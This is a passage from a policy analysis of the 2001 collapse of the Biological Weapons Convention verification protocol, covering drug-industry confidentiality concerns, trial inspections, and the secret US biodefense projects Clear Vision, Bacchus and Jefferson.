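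The article by Klotz and colleagues was a joint paper by members of two committees, one from PhRMA and one from the Federation of American Scientists, a group that supported a strong protocol. The industry side included managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome as well as Gillian Woollett, PhRMA's associate vice president for biologics and biotechnology. The scientists considered visits essential, and the industry authors thought that the risk outweighed the benefit. They did not settle that dispute. They agreed instead on what an American law carrying out the protocol should contain:

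- **Managed access.** Both the protocol and the law should define its rules, rights and limits clearly.
- **Control on site.** At private plants, the site manager and not the government should decide what inspectors could see.
- **Declarations.** A plant's owner should help prepare its declaration, and both the owner and the government should approve it. A procedure for settling disputes should exist before the first declarations fell due.
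- **Choice of inspectors.** The government should announce the names of proposed inspectors, notify the owners of declared plants and invite their comments.
- **Confidentiality agreements.** Everyone taking part in a visit should sign one based on standard industry terms. It would not cover information that was already public, that inspectors could prove they already had, or that they had lawfully received from someone else.

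The rule on site managers addressed the problem Pfizer's experience had raised. Tóth's draft gave control over access only to states, but a national law could have given it to American companies as well. Klotz and colleagues argued that managers know best what is confidential, what they can share and how else they could answer an inspector's question. They also thought the rule was consistent with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

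The protocol would still have required the United States to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors. If a manager refused too much, the government would have had to explain to the treaty organization a decision it had not made. The joint paper required the manager's decisions to be consistent with the Constitution and national security, but left open how the government should overrule a manager who was merely being stubborn.

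Majak instead proposed better government help for companies. If Congress provided the authority and money, the Commerce Department would prepare biological companies for inspections and accompany the inspectors, as it already did for chemical companies. He did not think the difficulties ruled out a worthwhile protocol. Mahley was even more optimistic, saying in the testimony carried by International Information Programs that he was confident the government could protect biological secrets as well as it protected chemical ones by the time a protocol took effect. Both men were defending the American negotiating position, which was less intrusive than some of the proposals then under discussion in Geneva.

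PhRMA declined to appear at that hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, regretted its "timidity" and hoped it would come to a later one. Woollett testified to the same subcommittee on 5 June 2001, seven weeks before the rejection. Rissanen (2001) reported in *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* that the administration's two witnesses that day sent written statements instead of attending.

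European governments considered the risks acceptable. Rissanen wrote that several members of the European Union had lobbied Washington in defense of a protocol. In June 2001, the Union's foreign ministers declared that Tóth's text had brought an agreement "within reach." Some of these governments had large drug industries and would have had little reason to press for a text that they expected to ruin those industries. This is indirect evidence about the companies, since ministers can overrule an industry. The American and European industries also overlapped. Glaxo Wellcome, a British company, employed one of PhRMA's authors in its American arm.

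### Inspections that had already taken place

Drug companies were used to having outsiders in their plants. In Smithson's account, carried by BWPP, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, can arrive without notice, look into any record or corner of a site and stay until they are satisfied. Companies also receive prospective business partners, who may be competitors in another market, so they had long practice in showing visitors around while protecting their secrets. Their experience with the FDA shows that companies can manage an intrusive inspection, but not that they could trust a treaty organization's staff, who might be beyond the reach of American law.

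The chemical inspections were a closer test because the inspectors were international. Brock found that all seven companies had worried most about proprietary information. They screened documents before handing them over and covered equipment that would have revealed a process. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, although doing so had taken money and effort.

By September 2000, the Commerce Department had hosted ten inspections at American chemical plants. Majak said inspectors had sometimes asked for more than the treaty allowed. When they did, his officials looked for another way to answer the question. For example, if an inspector wanted to examine a particular pipe, the company might show records of what flowed through it. Brock described inexperienced managers who were about to answer in too much detail until an official from Commerce or the Defense Department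 stepped in. Majak said his department had never had to force a company to disclose anything against its wishes.

These results counted against the claim that international inspectors would inevitably obtain trade secrets. Brock warned that seven companies were a very small sample. They were also chemical companies, and some of their methods would not work for biological ones. Inspectors at a chemical plant can calculate whether anything is missing by comparing what goes in with what comes out. Majak explained that this doesn't work in biology because microbes grow and change. Without this calculation, inspectors have more reason to ask for samples or batch records, which contain a biological company's secrets.

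Trial visits to biological plants produced conflicting evidence about the industry's fears. Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, told the September 2000 hearing that her department had conducted one at an American vaccine plant in October 1995. She said it had underscored the unique challenges of dealing with advanced dual-use biology. VERTIC, a London organization that studies treaty verification, counted a second American trial in 1996 and reported that loss of information had been a problem in both. Britain also ran trials and concluded that managed access could offset the problem. Other governments held a dozen trial visits in all, and Smithson saw little in the non-American data to support the industry's fears.

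The disagreement is hard to resolve because the governments that ran the trials also judged the results. Britain wanted visits in the protocol and found they could be safe, while the United States had doubts about visits and found them risky. In 2004 the verification scholar Trevor Findlay, quoted by VERTIC, complained that nobody had held a "large-scale, transparent exercise to demonstrate the case either way."

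To test Mahley's argument about inference more strictly, the organizers of a trial visit could give the visitors' notes to engineers from a competing company and ask them to estimate the plant's capacity or reconstruct its process. The host could then compare their answers with the truth. None of the results that officials described to Congress, or that VERTIC cited, came from such a test. They recorded whether the hosts felt they had kept their secrets, and a host may not notice what a clever visitor has worked out.

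Because the international organization did not exist, the trial visits also could not show how well it would protect its files over ten or twenty years, or what its inspectors would do when they left for other jobs. The industry's concern about foreign staff therefore rested on a judgment about people and institutions that a short visit could not settle.

### The trials that Congress ordered and the 2004 plan

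Congress had tried to get better evidence. The law of November 1999 called for a series of trial investigations and visits, during and after the negotiations, to make sure the procedures protected companies and research institutions as well as national security. In September 2000, Koch said the Defense Department was preparing its first exercise at one of its own sites. Majak had nearly secured a private plant for a trial, but its owner sold it, and the new owners were less willing to take part. He admitted that the commercial trials would probably come too late for the November 2000 negotiating round.

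PhRMA could have helped by finding companies to volunteer for trial inspections. Smithson contrasted it with the American chemical industry's trade association, which had organized such trials while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. PhRMA, she wrote, never got its members to test proposed inspection methods in a real trial, despite promising expert assistance in 1997. The companies' reluctance was understandable, since a trial carries some of the same risks as an inspection, but it also meant forgoing evidence that might have strengthened or weakened their case.

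Three years after the talks collapsed, industry scientists designed the trials themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, brought 14 of them together in March and June 2004. In CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), they reported more than 330 years of combined industry experience. Some had worked for large companies such as Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, and two had inspected biological weapons sites abroad. They disputed the view that inspectors would inevitably expose trade or defense secrets when monitoring the treaty.

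Their plan called for five days on site. Inspectors would start with a thorough tour, including the plant's collection of strains, and take a sample of a finished product. Next they would read a large set of records, interview managers and production staff, and check the answers against one another. They would look for anything that made no sense for the plant's stated business, such as a purchase of supplies its products did not require. A company could black out confidential data that had no bearing on the treaty.

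The scientists also disagreed with Majak about sampling. According to Smithson, they thought that a legitimate company would not object to giving inspectors a sample of its finished product. Competitors can often buy that product anyway. Samples from the middle of the process are more sensitive because they may contain the living strain. The scientists proposed that inspectors take these samples only if they found an important inconsistency, and store them in a locked box at the plant while the two sides tried to resolve it in other ways. A laboratory would analyze the samples only if those efforts failed, so in most inspections the strain would never leave the site.

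They were fairly confident that such inspections would work. Smithson reported that they rated 14 areas of a plant for how well inspectors could detect a mismatch with its stated purpose. They expected high or very high efficiency in seven, including supplies and the later stages of processing, and low efficiency only in the plant's procedures. They then read Tóth's draft and gave it a "D." They objected to its small teams and short tours, and wanted more rigorous inspections than the ones PhRMA had opposed as too risky.

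These scientists knew drug plants from working in the industry, so their view is strong evidence that the industry was not united. But they could not commit the companies they had worked for, and those companies would have borne the losses if the scientists were wrong. Their ratings were also predictions, which the trials were supposed to test, starting with simple exercises and moving on to harder ones at plants whose owners had volunteered. The volunteers would probably have been the companies with the least to fear, so even successful trials might not have convinced the rest.

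CSIS noted in November 2004 that the executive branch had still not met its obligations under the 1999 law. When Smithson returned to the subject in March 2011, the US government had not resumed trial inspections.

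## What the US biodefense program wanted to keep secret

The American government also had secrets that inspectors might uncover in its biodefense laboratories. In his speech of 25 July 2001, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), Mahley told the other delegations that the United States had the most extensive biodefense program any participant had described, and therefore the most national security interests at risk. He did not mention that American agencies had also been running projects the government had never described in public. Six weeks later, a newspaper disclosed three of them.

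### Why a defensive program has secrets

A government that develops a vaccine against a disease reveals that it thinks an enemy might use that disease. A full list of its projects reveals more, because a rival can also see what is missing. Suppose a government declares work on defenses against ten agents, of which eight have led to a vaccine or a drug and two have gone years without a result. No single entry looks like a secret, but anyone planning an attack would notice the two unsolved problems and any agent missing from the list.

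Many national security officials under both President Clinton and President Bush opposed the draft protocol. They argued that it would give potential adversaries a "road map" to what the United States considered its most serious vulnerabilities, according to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001).

Some information was more sensitive than the list itself. The public knew that the Pentagon was vaccinating soldiers against anthrax, but whether the vaccine would fail against some unusual strain was worth hiding, because an enemy who knew would also know how well the soldiers were protected. Detection methods were worth hiding too, because a government with a secret weapons plant could remove the signs it knew American intelligence looked for. And if a laboratory copies a foreign weapon, the copy shows how much the laboratory's government has learned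 about the original, which could endanger the source of that information.

*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) pointed out that Tóth's draft did not require states to disclose any vulnerabilities or national security information in their biodefense declarations. That is a good answer to the concern about test results but a weaker one to the road map argument, because a rival could draw conclusions from the declared facilities and the summary of the program's aims even if no single entry was secret.

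### How defense can look like offense

To test whether a vaccine works against a dangerous new strain, a laboratory needs the strain. If nobody will supply it, the laboratory may have to make it. Its staff are then doing some of the same work as weapons makers, and differ from them mainly in what they plan to do next.

American policy has accepted that biodefense can require some offensive research since the country gave up its germ weapons. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes the November 1969 directive, which confined the program to defensive purposes but added that this limit "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where defense requires it. The government study behind the directive also concluded that even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research. According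 to the study, an offensive program would emphasize mass production and turning agents into weapons.

Article I of the convention does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents and weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. The ban therefore starts with development, and Leitenberg notes that diplomats have not agreed on where research ends and development begins.

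Specialists usually rely on intent to tell defensive research from offensive research. Leitenberg did so in a 1970 study for a Stockholm peace research institute. He concluded that an observer could perhaps tell the two apart, but largely by knowing or suspecting the purpose of the whole national program. He later admitted that this reasoning was circular, since the observer needs the answer before looking at the evidence.

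Two weeks before the United States rejected the protocol, Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told Congress that judging intent typically requires detailed information from people with direct knowledge of a program. His testimony is printed in House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). He was explaining why the United States could not easily verify other countries' activities, but other countries had the same trouble verifying US activities. In April 2001 Long Zhou, an arms control official in the Chinese foreign ministry, told a meeting in Beijing that defensive research "can easily be offensive." Leitenberg, who reports the remark, thought Chinese officials believed the United States still had an offensive program. In the protocol talks, China strongly favored requiring the United States to declare all its biodefense activities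 and facilities.

Physical evidence is of limited help. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed about 40 characteristics that distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one. The signs of a weapons plant included military funding, heavy security, dangerous strains and a lack of commercial products. But the legitimate plant on the list was essentially a commercial one. An army laboratory that tests vaccines could have all four features, so an inspector who relied on the list might find an American biodefense site suspicious.

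Outsiders can also misread accurate information. In June 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group in Germany, accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because one of them held bacteria with genes for antibiotic resistance. According to Leitenberg, the genes were ordinary research markers, already present when the bacteria arrived from a Swedish defense laboratory. The group later called the work basic research, though it still wanted the army to destroy the bacteria. This episode supports Mahley's warning that inspections could lead to unfounded allegations, but it also shows that a laboratory can rebut such an allegation if it is free to explain its work.

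### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Miller and colleagues disclosed the three American projects in the New York Times on 4 September 2001.

| Project | Sponsor | Dates | Stated purpose | Status in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1997 to 2000 | Learn how well a Soviet-designed germ bomb would spread its contents | Finished |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | At about the same time as Clear Vision | Learn how easily someone could build a germ plant from commercial equipment, and what signs would give it away | Finished |
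| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm | From 1997, with plans for a modified anthrax strain from early 2001 | Prevent surprises from new threats, in this case by testing the American anthrax vaccine | Under way, but nobody had made the strain |

Clear Vision began with reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bombs. The CIA tried to obtain one of the bombs, failed, and approved a replica instead. Battelle, a military contractor, tested the replica. Intelligence officials said it lacked a fuse and other parts needed to work as a weapon.

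For Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a small plant in the Nevada desert. The plant and the model bomb used only simulants, harmless substances that behave like the germs in weapons.

Jefferson was a broader program that included studying scientific literature and consulting outside experts. Its most disputed part was a plan to reproduce a modified anthrax strain made in Russia. In 1997 Russian scientists published an account of the strain, which could defeat Russia's own vaccine, at least in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample to test the American vaccine, which was different. The Russians repeatedly promised one but did not send it. The CIA then planned to reproduce the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan in 2001.

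Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, answered questions about the projects on the day of the Times report, in a briefing recorded in International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001). She said that no work on the modified strain was under way, but that the Pentagon intended to proceed after further legal reviews and briefings to Congress. An update to the transcript added that a Russian laboratory had applied in August for a license to send the strain to the United States.

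The government had no central system for reviewing such projects. Former Clinton officials told the Times that the White House had not known the projects' full scope, that the Pentagon had not told it about the Nevada plant, and that nobody had briefed the President on the programs. The CIA's spokesman replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees on its own work.

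### The dispute over Article I

The Bush administration maintained that all three projects complied with the convention. On 4 September, White House spokesman Ari Fleischer called the work purely defensive and fully in accord with international agreements, as RFE/RL (2001) reported. Several international legal scholars disagreed.

Article I allows biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, but it makes no such exception for weapons, equipment and means of delivery. It bans any that are designed to use the forbidden agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict."

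Clear Vision raised the hardest question because it involved a model of a weapon. The CIA's lawyers concluded that the treaty permitted the work because its intent was defensive. White House aides learned of the project after it had started, and some doubted that its benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials debated the matter again and failed to agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it, and another official agreed.

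The two readings differ on whose purpose counts. On the strict reading, the convention bans the copy because Soviet engineers designed the bomb for war and a faithful copy has the same design. The paragraph on weapons contains no exception, which supports this view. The CIA's reading relies on the purpose of the people who built the copy, who wanted to measure a threat and not to attack anyone. The incomplete device and the use of harmless substances in the tests also strengthened the CIA's case. The convention provides no court to choose between these readings. The CIA was prepared to reopen the argument, but it ended the project in the last year of the Clinton administration.

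The government's case was strongest for Bacchus. The plant contained commercial equipment and harmless organisms, and Article I does not ban the mere ability to make a weapon. But the Pentagon said the project had shown that such a plant could produce pounds of deadly germs, and a foreign government would have had only America's word for what was in the tanks.

Bacchus looks worse alongside the other two projects. Some former Clinton officials told the Times that Washington would have made "vociferous protests" if a country it suspected had been working on a model bomb, a germ factory and a more potent anthrax at the same time. The United States judged other countries by the overall pattern of their work, but its lawyers had reviewed its own projects separately.

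The dispute over Jefferson concerned the paragraph on agents. Pentagon lawyers found the planned strain lawful because the military needed it to test a vaccine. Clarke told reporters that the convention allowed small, limited quantities of a known agent for such work, but Article I sets no amount. When reporters asked how much anthrax the Pentagon would make, Clarke said she was still trying to get a better definition.

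Elisa Harris coordinated US policy on the spread of biological weapons at the National Security Council from 1993 to 2001. In *Research Not to be Hidden*, a newspaper article of September 2001, she agreed that neither the Russian experiment nor the planned American copy broke the treaty, but she thought both raised legitimate concerns. The Russians had reportedly wanted a vaccine against a dangerous natural strain, and she asked whether a strain like the one they had made could occur in nature. The Americans instead justified their copy on the grounds that the Russian strain already existed. The CIA's hesitation suggests how much this justification depended on evidence that someone might use the strain as a weapon.

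Two former officials disagreed about the projects. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, once the chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the administration's interpretation a "gross misrepresentation" that could seriously harm the convention, according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001). James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the Times that the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal."

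### What the United States left out of its voluntary declarations

According to the Arms Control Association, the convention's annual information exchange covers biodefense programs and maximum-containment laboratories. The United States cosponsored the proposal on protective work at the 1986 review conference. At the next review conference, in 1991, US delegate Michael Moodie said that confidence was the key to the convention's success.

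Even so, the American declarations included neither Clear Vision nor Jefferson. They probably did not include Bacchus either, since the Pentagon had not even reported the Nevada plant to the White House. The omissions did not violate the convention itself, because the exchange was only politically binding. But Clarke said that Jefferson's existence had never been classified, only the details of some of its work. The government could therefore have named the project in a declaration without revealing a secret.

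The omissions hurt the United States when the projects came to light. It had no earlier declaration to cite as evidence of good faith, and it had to admit to the work and defend it at the same time.

### What officials knew in July 2001

When Mahley spoke, the public did not know about the three projects, but people in the government did. Some officials at the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department had reviewed or argued over Clear Vision. The Defense Intelligence Agency had been consulting lawyers about the anthrax strain since early that year. Neither the speech nor the Times article indicates whether Mahley knew about any of the projects.

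Biodefense secrecy in general influenced the decision, or at least the government's public case for it, because Mahley gave it a section of his speech. The evidence that the three projects influenced the decision is weaker. Unnamed administration officials told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was "a significant reason" for the rejection. When a reporter asked Clarke that same afternoon whether the wish to keep them confidential was related in any way to the decision, she replied, "Absolutely not." But a moment later she listed the exposure of American biodefense capabilities among the administration's concerns about the protocol.

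Clarke's two answers are compatible only if the projects were separate from the capabilities the administration wanted to protect, which is hard to believe. But the officials who contradicted her were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how close they were to the decision. No official quoted in the Times made the stronger claim that the United States rejected the protocol to hide treaty violations, and most of the government lawyers who had reviewed the projects thought they were legal.

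The protocol could have exposed the projects, though not as easily as some people assumed. A reporter at Clarke's briefing suggested that any member could have demanded an inspection and that the United States would have had to allow it. This overlooked the draft's voting rule and its limits on access. The Deputy Secretary of Defense had made a similar claim, warning of inspectors from Iraq and Iran. Leonard corrected it at a briefing for members of Congress on 15 November 2001, saying that a country could have refused inspectors of a particular nationality (excerpts in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001).

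The declarations were a more likely route to disclosure. Miller and colleagues expected the sites open to inspection to include Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, where the contractor was to make the modified anthrax. Finished projects could also have been disclosed, because each state's initial declaration had to cover ten years of past biodefense work. If the protocol had taken effect in 2004, that period would have included all of Clear Vision. American officials would have had to mention the project, at least in general terms, or leave it out of a legally binding declaration. They could hardly have argued that it was not biodefense, since they had argued that it was legal because its purpose was defensive.

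### The dilemma in Mahley's speech

Mahley acknowledged that Tóth's text was far from what some countries had wanted on biodefense and that it included several elements the United States had demanded. But he argued that no version of the declarations could work, and his argument did not depend on any particular project.

Mahley thought that Tóth's compromise exposed too much of the American biodefense program and still left room for a violator to hide. Suppose a country has 40 biodefense laboratories and the protocol requires it to declare the ten largest. A government that wants to cheat can do its weapons work in one of the other 30, and leaving that laboratory off its declaration raises no suspicion because the protocol doesn't require it to be listed. If the protocol requires all 40, the cheater can no longer legally leave a laboratory out, but an honest country has to show its rivals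 its whole defensive program. Mahley said that the risk to legitimate and sensitive information would then become "truly unbearable."

*Statement by Elisa D. Harris* (2001) summed up the administration's position as a complaint that the protocol was both too weak and too strong. The two complaints are compatible, because a protocol can fail to stop cheaters and still interfere with legitimate work. But Mahley's conclusion follows only if the risk outweighed the benefit at every point between ten laboratories and 40, and his speech offered no estimate of either. At the July hearing, John Tierney, a Democratic congressman, asked for the State Department's evaluation of the draft. Mahley agreed to provide it, but Congress had still not received it by mid-November. The evaluation may have contained good reasons that the government could not publish, but without it outsiders had to take the word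 "unbearable" on trust.

Pearson and colleagues noted that the exclusions Mahley complained about resulted partly from American requests for fewer biodefense declarations. They also accused him of comparing the protocol with a perfect system when the real alternative was the existing exchange, which was patchy and had no way to follow up on doubtful answers. They added that other countries with biodefense programs had studied the draft and not called it a threat to their security. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a country with a small program has less to lose.

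They also cited Article 13 of the draft, which said that nothing in the protocol impeded a state's right to develop protection against biological weapons. That addresses the fear that the protocol would forbid biodefense research, but the United States mainly feared that its research would be exposed, and a legal right to do the research would not have kept the results secret.

Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, addressed the other half of the dilemma at the November briefing. He said that the best way to hide an illegal program is "to bury it in a legal program," so he wanted every legal program declared and open to transparency measures. He expected inspections to drive a cheater to a completely secret site rather than catch the cheater in the act, and he considered this a gain. In a legal laboratory, a cheater can explain away a weapons program's staff and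 equipment. At a declared site, more people would also know about the concealment before each visit, and any of them might talk. He recalled that American experts kept arguing over whether the Soviet program existed until a whistleblower revealed it.

MacEachin's argument explains why a protocol could be useful even if some sites stayed hidden. But it depends on the comprehensive declarations that Mahley found unacceptable, so it strengthens the case for a protocol's benefits without reducing the risk he saw in those declarations.

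Harris argued that the risk was smaller than Mahley claimed. She told the same briefing that the draft protected sensitive information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention did, because it required less detail in declarations and set tighter limits on what visitors could do. The draft's challenge investigations followed the model of the chemical treaty, under which the American military had accepted managed access as adequate protection for its secret programs. Mahley himself had testified in September 2000 that chemical inspections at Defense Department sites had not sacrificed sensitive national security information.

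Harris was defending a policy she had helped to make. Her comparison is less reassuring for biodefense, where the secret may be which threats a laboratory studies. Guards can cover equipment during a visit, but a declaration has to disclose something about the program's purpose. Spain and Australia had tested the visits at their own biodefense facilities in 2000, and Pearson and colleagues counted these among the trials that had found minimal risk. But two trials abroad could not show what visitors might learn from the much larger American program.

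### The case for openness about biodefense

Critics also argued that the secrecy itself harmed security. If foreign governments cannot tell whether American work is defensive or offensive, they may start or expand their own programs in response and call them defensive too. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefense. The official added that Washington would have been the first to object if it had found such projects in another country.

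Leonard thought research on microbes or even munitions could be justified, depending on the details, but that scientists and the public should be able to examine it. "If we're not open, who's going to be open?" he asked. He told the Times that disclosure would be evidence of a "clean heart," and that when a secret program is exposed, other countries ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst.

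Clarke, by contrast, said that the less information hostile countries had about American defenses, the better. But when reporters asked about the disclosure of the three projects, she said she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the program. She was trying to reassure the public, and she had spent only a couple of days looking into the matter. Still, the Times had published more about the projects than a short summary in a declaration would have. If that did little damage, the government could probably have declared the projects' existence and purpose while keeping the test results secret.

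Openness about methods is more dangerous than openness about purposes. According to Leitenberg, the US government declassified many reports from its old weapons program, including some that explained in detail how to produce dangerous agents, and sold them cheaply to foreign and domestic buyers. Officials withdrew many of the reports from distribution in 2002, and Leitenberg thought the government should never have released them. The problem grew as biodefense expanded after 2001. Harris and Steinbruner calculated that biodefense funding at the National Institutes of Health rose from $53 million in fiscal year 2001 to a requested $1.8 billion in 2006, and they warned that some of the research would inevitably identify better methods of attack.

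The Russian anthrax experiment shows how hard it is to reassure a rival by publishing. Russian scientists had described their work at an international conference and in a peer-reviewed journal, which is roughly the openness that Leonard recommended, but the Pentagon reacted with alarm. Harris asked why, if Russia's intentions were peaceful, its scientists had not shared a sample with American researchers. American officials had learned from the article that the strain existed, but they could not test their vaccine against it, and they began planning to make the strain themselves in secret.

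## How protecting secrets reduced what inspections could show

Under the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, compliance measures were supposed to be reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible, consistent with the effective implementation of the system" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). These two requirements were hard to combine in biology. A visit that reveals less to a competitor usually reveals less to an inspector too, because both want to know what the plant can do.

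Shortly before the United States rejected the protocol, Barbara Hatch Rosenberg wrote in *Allergic Reaction* that inspectors needed to learn a plant's capabilities, but not exactly what it was doing, to judge whether those capabilities made sense for its stated purpose. Rosenberg chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists and strongly favored a protocol. But a plant's capacity was one of Mahley's examples of a trade secret, and inspectors can also use it to judge whether the plant is too large for the vaccine its operator claims to make. Putting a sheet over the fermenters to hide their capacity from competitors hides it from inspectors too.

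The same is true of a plant's layout. Smithson (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that signs of a covert weapons site might include an unusual arrangement of production or waste-treatment equipment, the wrong level of biosafety, or missing production steps that its supposed product would require. Inspectors can notice these signs only if they can see how the equipment fits together, which Mahley also counted among the industry's secrets.

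### The limits that Rosenberg blamed on the United States

Rosenberg accused American officials of weakening the draft and then complaining that it was weak. She listed five limits she said the United States had sought or obtained: narrower biodefense declarations, no declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants, no sampling during visits, host control of access, and a weaker stated purpose for visits. The negotiating records confirm most of these limits but often do not show who asked for them, because the drafts do not name the governments behind the wording in square brackets.

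The evidence is strongest for biodefense. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reported that the United States had tried to limit biodefense declarations to research and development for national security reasons. Other delegations wanted states to declare everything, and Tóth sided with them on which activities to declare.

Tóth made more concessions on facilities. A state would have had to declare laboratories doing certain kinds of work, such as research on what makes a germ virulent, if they had more than 15 staff or used 15 person-years of effort. If it had fewer than ten such laboratories, it could declare only the largest, provided they made up 80% of the total effort. Laboratories with as few as three staff counted only if a state had none that met these criteria. A country with a large program could therefore have left out a 12-person laboratory that a country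 with no other laboratories would have had to declare. The European Union accepted that no country would give up security for "excessive transparency," but regretted that Tóth had covered only some of the relevant activities.

Rosenberg's claim about production plants is harder to check because she dated the American decision to 2001, and Rissanen wrote that the US delegation made only one brief general statement in the formal meetings that spring. In any case, Tóth did not adopt the limit she described, since his text still covered some other production plants.

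Tóth's text ruled out sampling on visits, and Majak's testimony of September 2000 makes clear that the United States wanted this. On host control, Rosenberg said that the stricter rules of managed access had been replaced because of American pressure. Pearson and colleagues found that the detailed rules for random visits were essentially the same in Tóth's text as in the rolling text. Delegations had therefore settled most of these rules before he wrote his compromise, but the comparison does not show which government had pressed for them.

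According to Rosenberg, the United States got the stated purpose of visits changed from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations." Tóth's text used almost the same wording as the second phrase. The change would have mattered to a team that had seen too little, because under the first phrase it could have reported that it was unable to confirm a declaration, while "increasing confidence" gave it no clear test that a plant could fail.

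Other governments also wanted weaker visits. In September 1999, the Non-Aligned and other states proposed letting voluntary visits replace random ones without any minimum, so the number of random visits could have fallen to zero (Pearson 1999, *Visits*). One bracketed option would have limited random visits to biodefense sites and maximum-containment laboratories, exempting commercial plants. Rosenberg wrote that every Western country except the United States, and possibly Japan, wanted a stronger protocol. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification and the BWC* (2006), both Japan and Germany had consistently had qualms about some aspects of verification, Germany because of its large biotechnology industry.

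Rosenberg was right that the United States pushed for a less intrusive text, and the record supports her most clearly on biodefense and sampling. She probably overstated how strong the protocol would have been without American pressure, since the group worked by consensus and several other governments had reasons to limit visits. The United States also did not get everything it wanted. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) was asked whether other countries had compromised American positions away or ignored them, and he said both had happened.

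### Random visits to a partial list

Mahley's main argument against the visits was that they would reach too few of the relevant sites. In his speech of 25 July, he estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of facilities potentially relevant to the convention, and said that their number and locations changed often. He saw no hope of keeping a complete list accurate, and he argued that a shorter one would be an almost random selection from the sites a weapons maker could use. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of that list. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and said that it would deter nobody. The State Department (2001) repeated the point that October, saying that nobody could define a "reasonably bounded set of facilities" for declaration and inspection.

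Invented numbers illustrate the strength of this argument. Suppose a group of countries has 5,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them and receives 50 random visits a year. If a violator works at a site picked at random, that site has a one in ten chance of being on the list. A listed site has a one in ten chance of a visit each year, so the violator's site has a 1% chance of being visited in a given year. The table also gives the chance of at least one visit over ten years, if the list stays the same and the organization makes a new random selection each year.

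| Where the violator works | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of a visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A site picked at random | 1% | 6.5% |
| A declared site | 10% | 65% |
| An undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

The chance of being caught is lower than these chances of being visited. Lacey (2001), in *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol*, told Congress that a violator could easily conceal or clean up illegal work before inspectors arrived. If visits exposed one in five violators, a violator at a random site would have a 0.2% chance of being exposed each year.

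But violators choose their sites deliberately, and supporters of the protocol based their reply on this. Pearson thought it very unlikely that a government would risk illegal work at a declared site, even if visits were rare. In the illustration, a program that stayed at a declared site for ten years would probably receive at least one visit. Rosenberg noted that MacEachin's argument about legal programs also applied to commercial plants, which a violator would ideally want as cover because they make dual-use equipment and materials easier to buy. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* similarly described the aim as making any government considering a weapons program less certain that it could keep the program hidden.

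This reply shows that the 1% figure understates the value of visits, but only if the declared sites are much better suited to weapons work than the others. In the illustration, a violator can move the work from a declared site to any of 4,500 sites that don't have to be declared, most of which are ordinary laboratories and plants with their own innocent explanations. Lacey's examples of such sites included breweries, yogurt makers and academic laboratories.

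Mahley exaggerated when he called the selection of declared sites almost arbitrary. Tóth's criteria covered vaccine production, high containment and certain work with dangerous agents, all of which would help a weapons maker. But his text exempted many large drug makers from random visits, at least at first. MacEachin thought a violator would want commercial plants like theirs as cover. The exemption helped protect the companies' secrets, but it weakened the best argument for the visits. Pearson had warned in 1999 that if any category of declared facility escaped random visits, its declarations would become less accurate over time.

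Mahley also objected that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to build biological weapons. He was probably right, because countries with large biotechnology industries would declare the most facilities. But a violator at a declared site in a small country could have been at least as likely to receive a visit as one in a large country. Under Tóth's limits, a small country that declared five facilities would have received at least two visits in five years, an average chance of at least 8% a year for each facility. A large country that declared 100 would have received at most seven visits a year, or 7% for each.

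Inspections aimed at a suspicious site avoid the problem of randomness. At his news conference, Mahley said that investigations of suspect sites, including undeclared ones, might have "at least some value," although he did not think they would be effective under this protocol. Lacey agreed that they could help deter cheating but expected that a violator would have time to clean up before a team arrived.

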